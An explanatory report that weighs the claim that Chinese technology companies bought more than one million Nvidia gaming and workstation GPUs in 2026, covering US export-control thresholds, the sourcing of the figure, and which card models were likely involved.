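# The report that Chinese AI companies bought one million Nvidia GPUs in a single year: how to judge the number

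## The chips, the buyers and the limits on trade

On 13 October 2026 the technology site Tom's Hardware relayed a Financial Times report that Chinese technology companies had bought more than one million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation graphics cards to make up for a shortage of AI computing power (*Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*). The same day Reuters reported that Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips had fallen to 34%. That figure comes from the research firm IDC and also appears in China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026).

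Nvidia is a US company and the world's leading designer of AI chips. The US government limits what it may sell to China. According to one of the two reports, Chinese firms are buying Nvidia products in great numbers, while according to the other, Nvidia is losing ground in China. Whether the reports conflict depends on which products each one covers.

### Why AI runs on graphics chips

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images. A screen has millions of dots, and finding the colour of each one takes much the same arithmetic. A GPU can work on a great many dots at once because it has thousands of simple cores, while an ordinary processor has a small number of powerful ones. Nvidia's top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, has 21,760 cores.

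AI models need the same kind of work. A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a chip produces text by doing multiplications and additions with them. Most of the multiplications within each step do not depend on one another, so a GPU can do thousands at once. Any chip used mainly to train or run AI models is an AI accelerator, whether or not it is a GPU. Huawei's Ascend chips, for instance, are accelerators but cannot draw graphics.

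Training builds an AI model, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A company is training a model when it shows a program millions of labelled photographs and adjusts the program's parameters until it can tell a cat from a dog. When someone asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe, the chips that generate the answer are doing inference.

Training a large model splits one calculation across thousands of chips that must exchange results after every step, so slow links between them delay the whole calculation. In inference, a firm can run each request separately on a single chip or a small group. Inference also generally needs less computing power, as Stan (2026) notes in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. This difference matters for the Chinese purchases because graphics cards suit inference much better than training.

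### Gaming cards, workstation cards and data-centre chips

Nvidia's GeForce cards are for gaming on home computers. Its RTX PRO cards are for workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers, designers and film studios use. Its data-centre chips, such as the H20, H200 and B300, go into servers and are linked in large groups. The table compares one current gaming card and one workstation card with the H200, an older data-centre chip that Nvidia can still sell to China under licence.

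| | GeForce RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 5500 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Gaming card | Workstation card | Data-centre chip |
| Memory | 32 GB | 84 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB per second | 1.4 TB per second | 4.8 TB per second |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 600 W | 700 W |
| Price | $1,999 at launch | About $11,400 in Chinese bulk orders; $17,999 at one US reseller | No public list price |

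The figures for the two cards come from TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*, and those for the H200 come from Nvidia. The gaming card and the workstation card use the same chip, with the same number of active cores. They differ mostly in the board around it, and above all in the memory.

Memory limits which models a chip can run. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a mid-sized language model from 2023, has 70 billion parameters, which take up 70 GB when stored at one byte each. The RTX PRO 5500 can hold them all with some room left for working data, while the RTX 5090 can hold less than half. An H200 could just about fit the model at two bytes per parameter, a more precise format. Many newer models are several times larger, so a firm has to split them over several chips whichever product it buys.

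Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, limits how fast it can write an answer. A chip running a model like Llama 2 reads all the parameters again for each word fragment it writes. Reading 70 GB takes about 50 milliseconds on the RTX PRO 5500 workstation card and about 15 on the H200 data-centre chip, so a single user can get at most about 20 fragments a second from the first and nearly 70 from the second. Operators ease this limit by serving many users with each reading. Although the workstation card costs several times as much as the gaming card, it has 22% less bandwidth, because Nvidia gave it a larger memory with a narrower connection.

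The widest gap between graphics cards and data-centre chips is in how fast they can exchange data with each other. Nvidia's data-centre chips use a dedicated connection, NVLink, which on the H200 moves 900 GB per second. The standard slot that connects a card to the rest of a computer moves 128 GB per second, about a seventh as much. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* specifications state that the card has no NVLink, and the RTX PRO 5500 uses the same silicon, so it presumably has the same limitation. Nvidia's *DGX B300* server joins eight chips, with a total of 2.1 TB of memory and 14.4 TB per second of NVLink bandwidth. Graphics cards bought in large numbers will therefore not work together as well as B300s do.

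Price varies just as much. A million cards would cost about $2 billion at the RTX 5090's launch price and $11.4 billion at the price in the Chinese orders for the RTX PRO 5500. Launch prices are a poor guide, since by November 2026 buyers could hardly find an RTX 5090 near $1,999, according to TechRadar. Data-centre chips are even harder to price because customers usually negotiate for whole servers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million, but that price reflects how scarce the chips are in China and is little help in estimating what ordinary customers pay elsewhere.

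A gaming card can stand in for a data-centre chip because both run CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform that most AI software is written for. A firm that moves a model from an H20 to a GeForce card may have to split the model up differently, but it can keep most of its code. Moving to a Chinese accelerator means rewriting or translating that code.

### The buyers and their Chinese suppliers

Four companies account for much of the demand for AI computing in China. ByteDance owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao. Alibaba runs shopping sites and a large cloud business, and develops the Qwen family of models. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business. Baidu runs the country's best-known search engine and makes the Ernie models.

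Citing two people familiar with the matter, Reuters reported on 20 October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards. BNN Bloomberg carried the story as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Readers can easily confuse this figure with the one million, which covers cards that Chinese companies had already bought, according to the Financial Times. The three million are orders for a single new model, which Lilly (2026) described in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* only in mid-September.

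These companies could also buy from Chinese chipmakers. The largest by far is Huawei, the telecommunications equipment maker, which shipped more than 812,000 AI chips to Chinese customers in 2025, around half of all domestic shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*. Alibaba's T-Head shipped 265,000, while Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin and the independent designer Cambricon shipped around 116,000 each. Hygon, which also makes general-purpose server processors, shipped a smaller but still sizeable number. These figures imply that all Chinese suppliers together shipped about 1.6 million AI chips that year, so a million Nvidia cards would be a large addition by count, whatever they add in computing power.

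Alibaba and Baidu therefore stand on both sides of the market. Alibaba designs accelerators of its own and still ordered Nvidia workstation cards.

The Chinese chips vary a good deal. Tom's Hardware cites a February 2026 study in which Huawei's Ascend 910C came close to Nvidia's H100, the H200's predecessor, in computing power but had less memory bandwidth. Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR reportedly has a memory bandwidth of 1.4 TB per second, the same as the RTX PRO 5500. T-Head's Zhenwu 810E has slightly more memory than that card, at 96 GB, but only about half the bandwidth. On these measures the RTX PRO 5500 is a reasonable rival to the Chinese accelerators, even though Nvidia designed it for workstations rather than data centres. The comparison does not extend to training. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) found that Nvidia kept its lead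 in training the most advanced models while Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon took a larger role in the market.

### The limits on trade

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then needed a US Commerce Department licence to sell Chinese customers its best data-centre chips at the time, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions that exchanged data with other chips more slowly and so stayed within the limits.

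In October 2023 the department tightened the rules, replacing the test of link speed with one based on processing speed. The new test covered the A800 and H800, but also a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 4090, so the legal status of each card matters in any count of what Chinese firms bought. Nvidia then produced the H20, a data-centre chip for the Chinese market with much less computing power but high memory bandwidth.

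In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, which halted sales. In July it promised to grant licences. Since early 2026 it has reviewed exports of the more powerful H200 case by case and attached conditions to the licences. BNN Bloomberg reports that the government still does not allow Nvidia to sell the B300 to Chinese buyers.

Nvidia can sell products that fall below the US limits, usually called "export-compliant", to China without an individual licence. The category has existed throughout, but Chinese firms have not always wanted the products in it. In 2025 they showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, a workstation card that Nvidia had cut down to meet the rules, because they hoped that Washington would soon let them buy something better. Stan reports that, according to two of Reuters' sources, this hope had since faded while computing power stayed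 scarce. On this account, the workstation cards that Chinese firms rushed to buy in 2026 seem to have been their second choice.

The Chinese government wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and has supported the domestic industry with energy subsidies, heavy investment and orders to install its hardware. Where domestic chips could not yet replace Nvidia's for training, the government withdrew its demand that firms use them, according to Tom's Hardware. But Chinese companies still need approval at home to import Nvidia chips that meet the US rules, according to China Money Network, so China may block chips that the US allows to be exported.

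Neither set of rules stops a Chinese company from renting Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad, and many do, but renting may be getting harder. In November 2026 Downing reported that Nvidia was holding its overseas cloud partners to a 51% non-Chinese quota. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese AI firms were by then hurrying to secure capacity because they feared Washington would also restrict remote use. If renting becomes harder, cards that a company can own and keep in China become more attractive, even if they are slower.

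### What a reader has to settle

Tom's Hardware took the one-million figure from the Financial Times, which relied on industry insiders, so its reliability depends on what those insiders were in a position to know. It also matters which cards the companies bought, because "gaming and workstation" covers products that differ widely in memory and price, and some of them fall under US controls. Even if the companies ordered a million cards, they may not have received them, since an order is a weak sign of a delivery in this market. One source told Reuters that Nvidia's partners might receive 5% to 10% of the RTX PRO 5500s they had asked for. *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, a later report from Tom's Hardware, put the proportion lower still. The number of cards is also a poor guide to how much computing they provide, because they lack the bandwidth and the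 links of data-centre chips. Market data could help to check the figure, but a count of data-centre accelerators may leave out graphics cards altogether.

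## Tracing the number to its source

The one-million figure reached the Tom's Hardware headline in several steps. Unnamed industry insiders spoke to the Financial Times, which published a report. A Tom's Hardware writer summarised the report, and someone condensed that summary into a headline. The description of the Financial Times report below comes from outlets that cite it, not from the article itself.

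### What changed between the article and the headline

In its headline, Tom's Hardware reports that "Chinese AI companies" bought "1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year", but the article opens by reporting that Chinese "tech companies" have bought "more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs".

The headline's most serious omission is the words "gaming and workstation". Nvidia's data-centre chips are also GPUs, so someone who reads only the headline could easily think Chinese companies bought a million H200s, which are much more capable. The headline number also isn't a total for Nvidia in China, because Chinese companies obtained some data-centre chips in 2026 as well.

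"Tech companies" is a wider group than "AI companies". It could include a cloud operator that rents out its cards, or a games company that buys workstation cards for its artists. But the article gives AI computing as the purpose of the purchases, so the change in wording probably affects the description of the buyers more than the count. "More than 1 million" is a lower limit, which the headline turns into a total. The intended figure was probably not far above one million, since people seldom use that phrase for 1.8 million.

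The word "bought" in the earlier article is weak evidence that the Financial Times meant completed purchases. A week later, Tom's Hardware reported in *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were spending $35 billion on orders. Reuters had reported only that the companies placed orders with a sticker price of that amount, and that Nvidia could not promise to fill them.

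### The period

The opening paragraphs of the Tom's Hardware article give no dates for the purchases. Their only mention of time is "this year", which refers to a doubling of China's own AI chip production. The headline gives the period of the purchases as "a single year", while a Russian account of the same Financial Times report gives it as "this year".

"This year" and "a single year" may refer to the same period, but not necessarily. As of 13 October 2026, purchases made "this year" would cover about nine and a half months. "A single year" could equally mean the twelve months to October, or a forecast for all of 2026 that includes cards nobody had yet bought.

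A million cards in nine and a half months is a rate of nearly 1.3 million a year, so the choice of period can change the annual rate by more than a quarter. But the purchases were probably uneven, so scaling the number up to a full year would be unwise. Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that China added the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card, to its customs ban list on 15 May. Companies may have bought far more of that card before the ban than after it.

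### The industry insiders

Tom's Hardware credits the number to the Financial Times and cites the insiders for the view that the purchases show a continued reliance on US hardware. The insiders probably supplied the number too, but the wording does not establish this. The Financial Times could also have taken it from an analyst's estimate or a company document, or added up figures from several people.

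"Insiders" implies at least two people, but readers can't tell where they work or whether each of them knew the total. Reuters was more exact about its sources for the RTX PRO 5500 orders. In the version that BNN Bloomberg carried, two people gave the size of the three companies' orders and two gave the total for all Chinese customers, but only one gave Nvidia's production limit for 2027. Readers can therefore trust the first two figures somewhat more than the third. Tom's Hardware doesn't give enough detail about the sources for readers to judge the one-million figure in this way.

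Some of the vagueness may come from the retelling, since the Financial Times often gives the number of its sources. It cited two people with knowledge of the matter for a January 2026 report on the H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments* (2026). In September 2025 it cited three for a report that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips.

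The newspaper later narrowed that September report by removing the word "all" from its reference to Nvidia AI chips, which led to a correction in Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). The corrected summary names one product, the RTX Pro 6000D workstation card. The one-million figure is a claim about extent, which reporters working from anonymous sources can get wrong even when they are right about the event.

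### Who could count the cards

Nvidia sells most of its gaming GPUs to card makers, which build them into cards and sell the cards to distributors. The distributors supply shops, traders and server builders. A server builder may put eight cards into one machine for a technology company. Each firm sees only part of the trade.

Nvidia knows how many GPUs of each model it has supplied, but not always where they end up. Its public accounts don't reliably show this either. Nikkei Asia noted that sales billed to Singapore made up 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025, but products shipped there made up less than 2%. A distributor knows its own sales, but its customer may be another trader who will resell the cards.

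Server builders can more easily separate AI use from gaming because they assemble machines for data centres. Reuters' *Exclusive-China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* lists H3C, Inspur, Lenovo and xFusion among the firms that handle Nvidia's AI chips in China. A manager at one of them could know that firm's volume exactly but would have to estimate the volume handled by other firms.

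Buyers know exactly what they ordered, and sometimes they must publish it. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026) reports that Tansun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed company, disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 RTX PRO 5500 cards. A filing like this is much firmer evidence than an insider's estimate, but it would take fifty purchases of that size to reach a million. The filing also included a warning that the cards might arrive late or in smaller numbers.

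Chinese officials may know the most about these purchases. According to 字母榜's *2300多亿抢工作站显卡，大厂等它来救急* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the industry ministry asked some companies in late September to report how many RTX PRO 5500 cards they planned to buy and what they would use them for. Those reports would cover only planned purchases of one model, not cards the companies already had.

The research group Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia has shipped by splitting the company's data-centre revenue among chip models and dividing by each model's estimated price. That revenue excludes gaming GPUs, so the method cannot confirm or refute a count that includes them. Anyone who gave a national total for gaming and workstation cards had most likely extrapolated from one part of the trade or added up figures for several parts.

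### How the count could go wrong

Adding up different firms' sales can count the same card more than once. Suppose a distributor sells 1,000 cards to a trader, the trader sells them to a server builder, and the server builder sells them to ByteDance. An insider who adds up the three firms' sales gets 3,000 cards instead of 1,000.

Conditions in 2026 encouraged this kind of resale. 字母榜 cites media reports that some vendors were modifying RTX 5090s or building custom servers to supply AI computing power, while some traders hoarded cards in the hope of higher prices. The trade price had passed 50,000 yuan (more than $7,000), over three times the launch price. People holding stock at such prices also have a reason to exaggerate demand to journalists.

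The large technology companies may sell to one another too. Chen, in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*, relayed a 2025 report by the business outlet Caijing that Tencent had bought about 2 billion yuan worth of GPUs from ByteDance, mainly H20s. ByteDance called the report untrue. If Caijing was right, ByteDance sold Tencent about 23,000 chips at around $12,000 each, and a survey that asked both companies about their purchases would have counted those chips twice.

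Company purchases are also hard to separate from purchases by gamers. A distributor's records may show how many RTX 5090s it sold in China but not how many went into home computers. An insider who started with total sales and assumed that companies had bought nearly all the cards would overestimate the companies' purchases. An estimate can also be too low, because cards that a company buys through shops or small traders look like ordinary consumer sales.

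Counting orders can inflate a total even further. In a shortage, a buyer may place the same order with several suppliers and keep whichever delivery arrives first. *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026) reports that Chinese orders for the RTX PRO 5500 grew from more than six million in October to more than ten million by early December, although Nvidia planned to make only six million over the next one to two years. Some of those orders are probably duplicates. Commercial shipments of the card were due to start only in 2027, so any RTX PRO 5500s included in the one million would be undelivered orders.

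Overcounting seems more likely than undercounting, because resale, duplicate orders and purchases by gamers all push the count up. But insiders in China could also miss smuggled cards and cards that Chinese companies bought for their data centres abroad.

### Earlier reports of one million

A search for "one million Nvidia GPUs" and China also brings up an older story about a different product. In spring 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked Nvidia to ship about one million H20 data-centre chips, ideally by the end of May. One person briefed on the orders gave that number and said deliveries had fallen short because of the April licence requirement. A second source valued the orders at more than $12 billion and said several billion dollars' worth had shipped. If "several" means four to six, the companies received roughly 330,000 to 500,000 chips.

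Other outlets soon reported the request as a stockpile. In the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*, Klotz wrote that the three companies had "accumulated around 1 million H20s". In *China reportedly stockpiled US$12B worth of Nvidia H20 chips*, Chiang and Li described them as stockpiling "up to one million units". TechNode wrote that they had "secured" a million, but added that it was unclear whether Nvidia had delivered them all.

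The same two numbers had already appeared for 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would ship more than a million H20s to China that year for over $12 billion (TechNode, 2024), and Fortune (2025) later reported analysts' estimates that about a million had shipped. This fits Nikkei Asia's description of the 2025 request as roughly a full year's supply. But neither total is certain. heise online's *Chinese companies order more H20 chips from Nvidia for DeepSeek* noted that the 2024 estimate was well above the figure in an earlier study, which found that the leading Chinese buyers together took less than half a million Nvidia accelerators. For 2025, Liu, in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*, put H20 orders in the first three months at $16 billion or more, a third above Nikkei Asia's figure, though possibly for a larger group of companies.

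Another figure of one million comes from orders for the H200. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had expected more than one million orders from Chinese clients, while Quartz cited a Reuters report that more than two million H200s were on order for that year. Far fewer were delivered. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* reports that the two companies each received about 10,000 when China relaxed its import controls.

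| Period | Product | Number | What it counts | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | H20 data-centre chip | About 1 million | Analysts' estimate of shipments | Fortune |
| Early 2025 | H20 data-centre chip | About 1 million | Chips requested by three companies and only partly delivered | Nikkei Asia |
| January 2026 | H200 data-centre chip | More than 1 million | Orders that Nvidia expected | Reuters, citing the Financial Times |
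| October 2026 | Gaming and workstation cards | More than 1 million | Cards that companies had reportedly bought | Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times |

The product name is a safer way to distinguish these stories than the value of the purchases, which can be similar for different products. A million RTX PRO 5500s, for example, would cost nearly as much as a million H20s.

### How much the sourcing supports

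There is little reason to doubt that the Financial Times reported more than one million gaming and workstation cards. Chinese companies were very likely buying such cards for AI on a large scale, since the price of the RTX 5090, Tansun's filing and the orders Reuters reported from separate sources all support this.

The total is plausible but much less certain. It depends on one newspaper and on people whose position in the trade is unknown. Anonymous counts of Nvidia chips in China have differed by a factor of two before, so a true figure of either 600,000 or 1.5 million would not be surprising.

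The sourcing is too weak to show that the purchases fell within one calendar year, that the companies had received all the cards, or that every card went to AI work. It does not support the claim that Chinese companies bought a million data-centre chips at all. A fair version of the claim is that, according to the Financial Times, Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards by October 2026, over a period of perhaps a year.

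## Working out which cards were bought

Tom's Hardware describes the million cards only as gaming and workstation GPUs, and says in its headline that they comply with US export controls. About a dozen current Nvidia products fit that description, from small gaming cards with 8 GB of memory to workstation cards with 72 GB. A reader can narrow the list by checking which cards Nvidia could legally sell to China and when each one was on the market.

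### How the US rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, keeps a list of controlled goods. Advanced chips come under entry 3A090. The version of that entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as follows:

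TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip could do each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of the work in an AI model. Chipmakers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the formula includes a 2, and 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied.

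Chips can usually do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. TPP cancels this out by multiplying speed by bit length. In the bureau's example, a chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts. The bureau assumes the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, so a speed claimed in an Nvidia brochure can determine a card's legal status.

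The controls cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Below that, they cover only chips "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" that also have a high enough performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The bureau controls a data-centre chip if it has a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, or a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6. Gaming and workstation chips with a TPP below 4,800 fall outside the entry, whatever their density.

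This exemption is valuable to Nvidia. The H20, which Nvidia designed to pass the data-centre test, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just inside both limits. The RTX 5090 D, a gaming card for China, has twice that TPP. Its chip measures about 750 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.3, so it would have fallen into the most tightly controlled group if Nvidia had marketed it for data centres.

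The exemption depends on what Nvidia designed and marketed the chip for. Gaming cards keep their classification even if a Chinese company fills a data centre with them. However, the United States also has separate controls on goods for Chinese supercomputers, which apply regardless of the chip.

Exports of a gaming card with a TPP above 4,800 may still be allowed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which an exporter notifies the bureau before shipping instead of applying for a licence. In the 2025 text, the exception still covers fast chips that are not meant for data centres. An exporter can also apply for an ordinary licence. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved some applications for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.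 It set ceilings of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 GB per second for memory bandwidth, which the H200 meets. The RTX 5090 still needs permission, although it is far below both ceilings and much slower than the H200.

### The RTX 5090 and the RTX 5090 D

Nvidia advertises the speed of its gaming cards in "AI TOPS", or trillions of AI operations per second. It lists 3,352 for the RTX 5090 and 2,375 for the RTX 5090 D. In the current generation, these are 4-bit operations with sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because a developer has set some of the model's parameters to zero. The export rules count only dense performance, which excludes this shortcut, so the first step is to halve the advertised speed.

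| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090 D |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised speed (4-bit, sparse) | 3,352 | 2,375 |
| Dense speed (half of that) | 1,676 | 1,187.5 |
| TPP (dense speed × 4 bits) | 6,704 | 4,750 |
| Compared with the 4,800 limit | 40% above | 1% below |

The result doesn't need to be doubled for the 2 in the formula, because Nvidia already counts the multiplication and the addition separately in its figures. Using the 8-bit speeds gives the same answer. The RTX 5090 does 838 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, and 838 × 8 is 6,704.

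Skipping the halving gives the RTX 5090 D a TPP of 9,500, which would wrongly suggest that Nvidia was breaking the law. Multiplying the dense speed by eight instead of four gives the same wrong number, an easy mistake because Nvidia quoted 8-bit speeds for its previous generation. The RTX 4090 D, the China card of that generation, had an advertised speed of 1,177. Halving that to 588.5 and multiplying by eight gives a TPP of about 4,708, so Nvidia has aimed just below the limit with both cards.

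The RTX 5090 and the RTX 5090 D have the same number of cores and run games at about the same speed. Nvidia slowed only the AI arithmetic on the RTX 5090 D, so the number of cores is a poor guide to a card's legal status. The RTX PRO 5500 has the same number of active cores, and at full speed its TPP would probably be close to that of the RTX 5090. Tom's Hardware calls the card fully compliant with US restrictions. If so, Nvidia has presumably slowed its AI arithmetic as well, but the company has not published the card's TPP.

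The RTX PRO 5000, a smaller workstation card, passes without any such adjustment. Nvidia's datasheet (2026) lists 14,080 cores and 2,064 AI TOPS. The TOPS figure gives a TPP of 4,128, which is 14% below the limit, assuming it is again a sparse 4-bit speed. It almost certainly is, because it is about 32 times the card's ordinary 32-bit speed, the same ratio as on the RTX 5090.

### The bandwidth limits of April 2025

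Nvidia could have kept selling the H20 if the rules had limited only TPP, but the licence requirement of April 2025 was based on new bandwidth limits. As a result, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

The new limits became public through Intel, which told its Chinese customers that some of its own AI chips would need licences. According to investingLive, a chip needs one if it meets any of these conditions:

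- its memory bandwidth is 1,400 GB per second or more
- its input-output bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips and the rest of the computer, is 1,100 GB per second or more
- the two together come to 1,700 GB per second or more

TrendForce (2025) gives the same three numbers, but both outlets got them from one Financial Times report, so they do not confirm each other. Nvidia's later cards for China are better evidence because their bandwidths are just under 1,400 GB per second.

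The H20 reads its memory at about 4,000 GB per second, nearly three times the limit, because it uses high-bandwidth memory. This consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, and each stack has more than a thousand data lines. Graphics cards use a cheaper kind called GDDR, in which separate chips sit around the processor on the circuit board and have only 32 data lines each.

On the RTX 5090, 16 memory chips supply 512 lines, and each line carries 28 billion bits per second. Dividing by eight to turn bits into bytes gives 1,792 GB per second. With 12 memory chips there are 384 lines, and the same calculation gives 1,344, which is the bandwidth of the RTX PRO 5000. (HotHardware's *NVIDIA Upgrades RTX Pro 5000 Blackwell GPU With Monstrous 72GB VRAM* gives that card 512 lines, but this does not fit its bandwidth, and Nvidia's datasheet has 384.)

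The limit on input-output bandwidth hardly affects graphics cards, because a computer's standard slot carries 128 GB per second, about a ninth of the limit.

Ordinary graphics memory therefore makes it easier to stay within the limits but does not guarantee it. The RTX 5090 D had the same memory as the RTX 5090. Its memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second exceeded the memory limit, and its total of 1,920 GB per second with the slot included exceeded the combined limit. Digital Citizen's *China reportedly blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090 D v2* explains that Nvidia made the RTX 5090 D V2 after export restrictions had affected the original. The V2 has 12 memory chips instead of 16, which reduces its memory from 32 GB to 24 GB and narrows the memory connection. Its memory bandwidth is 1,344 GB per second and its combined total is 1,472, so it is within both limits.

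If the RTX 6000D, a workstation card that some outlets call the RTX Pro 6000D, was legal to sell, it was because its speed and bandwidth were low enough. Reuters put its bandwidth at 1,398 GB per second in August 2025, just under the limit. Saleem's *NVIDIA Beats Chinese Government’s Attempts To Shun Its AI Chips* relayed a different explanation from US brokers, that the card needed no separate licence because it lacked high-bandwidth memory and was mainly for inference. But entry 3A090 does not distinguish between inference and training, and it controls high-bandwidth memory only as a separate product, not when it is packaged with a processor.

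### The candidates

The table gives the main specifications and prices of the cards that Chinese companies could have bought for AI. It includes the RTX 5090 because Chinese buyers get hold of it even though it is not export-compliant.

| Card | Type | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP | Price in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming | 24 GB | 1,008 | About 4,708 | 12,999 yuan at launch |
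| RTX 5090 D | Gaming | 32 GB | 1,792 | 4,750 | 16,499 yuan at launch |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | Gaming | 24 GB | 1,344 | 4,750 | 16,499 yuan at launch |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 32 GB | 1,792 | 6,704 | Over 50,000 yuan between traders in 2026 |
| RTX 6000D | Workstation | 84 GB, according to leaks | 1,398 | Unpublished | About 50,000 yuan in 2025 |
| RTX PRO 5000 | Workstation | 48 or 72 GB | 1,344 | 4,128 | No list price |
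| RTX PRO 5500 | Workstation | 84 GB | About 1,400 | Unpublished | About $11,400 (roughly 80,000 yuan) in bulk orders |

The launch prices are probably too low for 2026, because AI demand had pushed up the price of the RTX 5090 both in China and elsewhere. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* reported in May that the card cost $5,300 on the Korean grey market.

The total could also include cheaper cards, such as the RTX 5080. It has a TPP of about 3,600 and a memory bandwidth of 960 GB per second, so Nvidia can sell the ordinary version in China. Its 16 GB of memory makes it a poor choice for large language models, but a company could use it for image generation or small models. An insider who counted every gaming card that went to a technology company would have included it.

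Legal status depends on both governments. The next table shows the position of each card in late 2026.

| Card | On sale | US position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 D | December 2023 until its successor came out in January 2025 | Within the limits | No known ban on this model |
| RTX 5090 D | January 2025 until the V2 replaced it in August 2025 | Over the bandwidth limits, so it needs a licence | No known ban on this model |
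| RTX 5090 D V2 | Since August 2025 | Within the limits | Reported import ban since 15 May 2026, which one card maker denied |
| RTX 5090 | Since January 2025, officially only outside China | Over the TPP and bandwidth limits | No known ban on this model |
| RTX 6000D | From the second half of 2025; Nvidia has since given it up | Sold as export-compliant | Regulator told large companies in September 2025 to stop buying it |
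| RTX PRO 5000 | 48 GB version since 2025, 72 GB version since December 2025 | Within the limits | No known ban on this model |
| RTX PRO 5500 | Commercial deliveries due from early 2027 | Reported to be export-compliant | No known ban on this model |

"No known ban" does not mean that a company can import the card freely, since it may still need approval at home.

### Chinese action against particular models

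The RTX 5090 D V2 is the only gaming card that China has reportedly singled out. The main evidence again comes from the Financial Times, relayed by Tom's Hardware in *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The newspaper reported, citing a document and two people with knowledge of the matter, that customs had added the card to a list of banned goods on 15 May 2026.

Peddie reported in *Second best not good enough, says China* that the ban covered only this card, and that customs told logistics companies and card makers it would not approve imports. Wccftech's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 D v2* attributed a similar notice to Chinese motherboard manufacturers. That may be a second source for the ban, though Wccftech referred to market rumours. The Next Web noted that the customs administration had not published a formal notice or given a reason.

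One of the companies that should have received such a notice denied that there was a ban. In *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*, Mujtaba (2026) reports that the Chinese card maker Colorful told him at a trade fair in early June that no such decision had been made and that it was still making and selling the card. Colorful had a commercial reason to reassure customers, since it was also showing a new version for enthusiasts. But it would have been unlikely to launch that version if it expected its supply of GPUs to stop.

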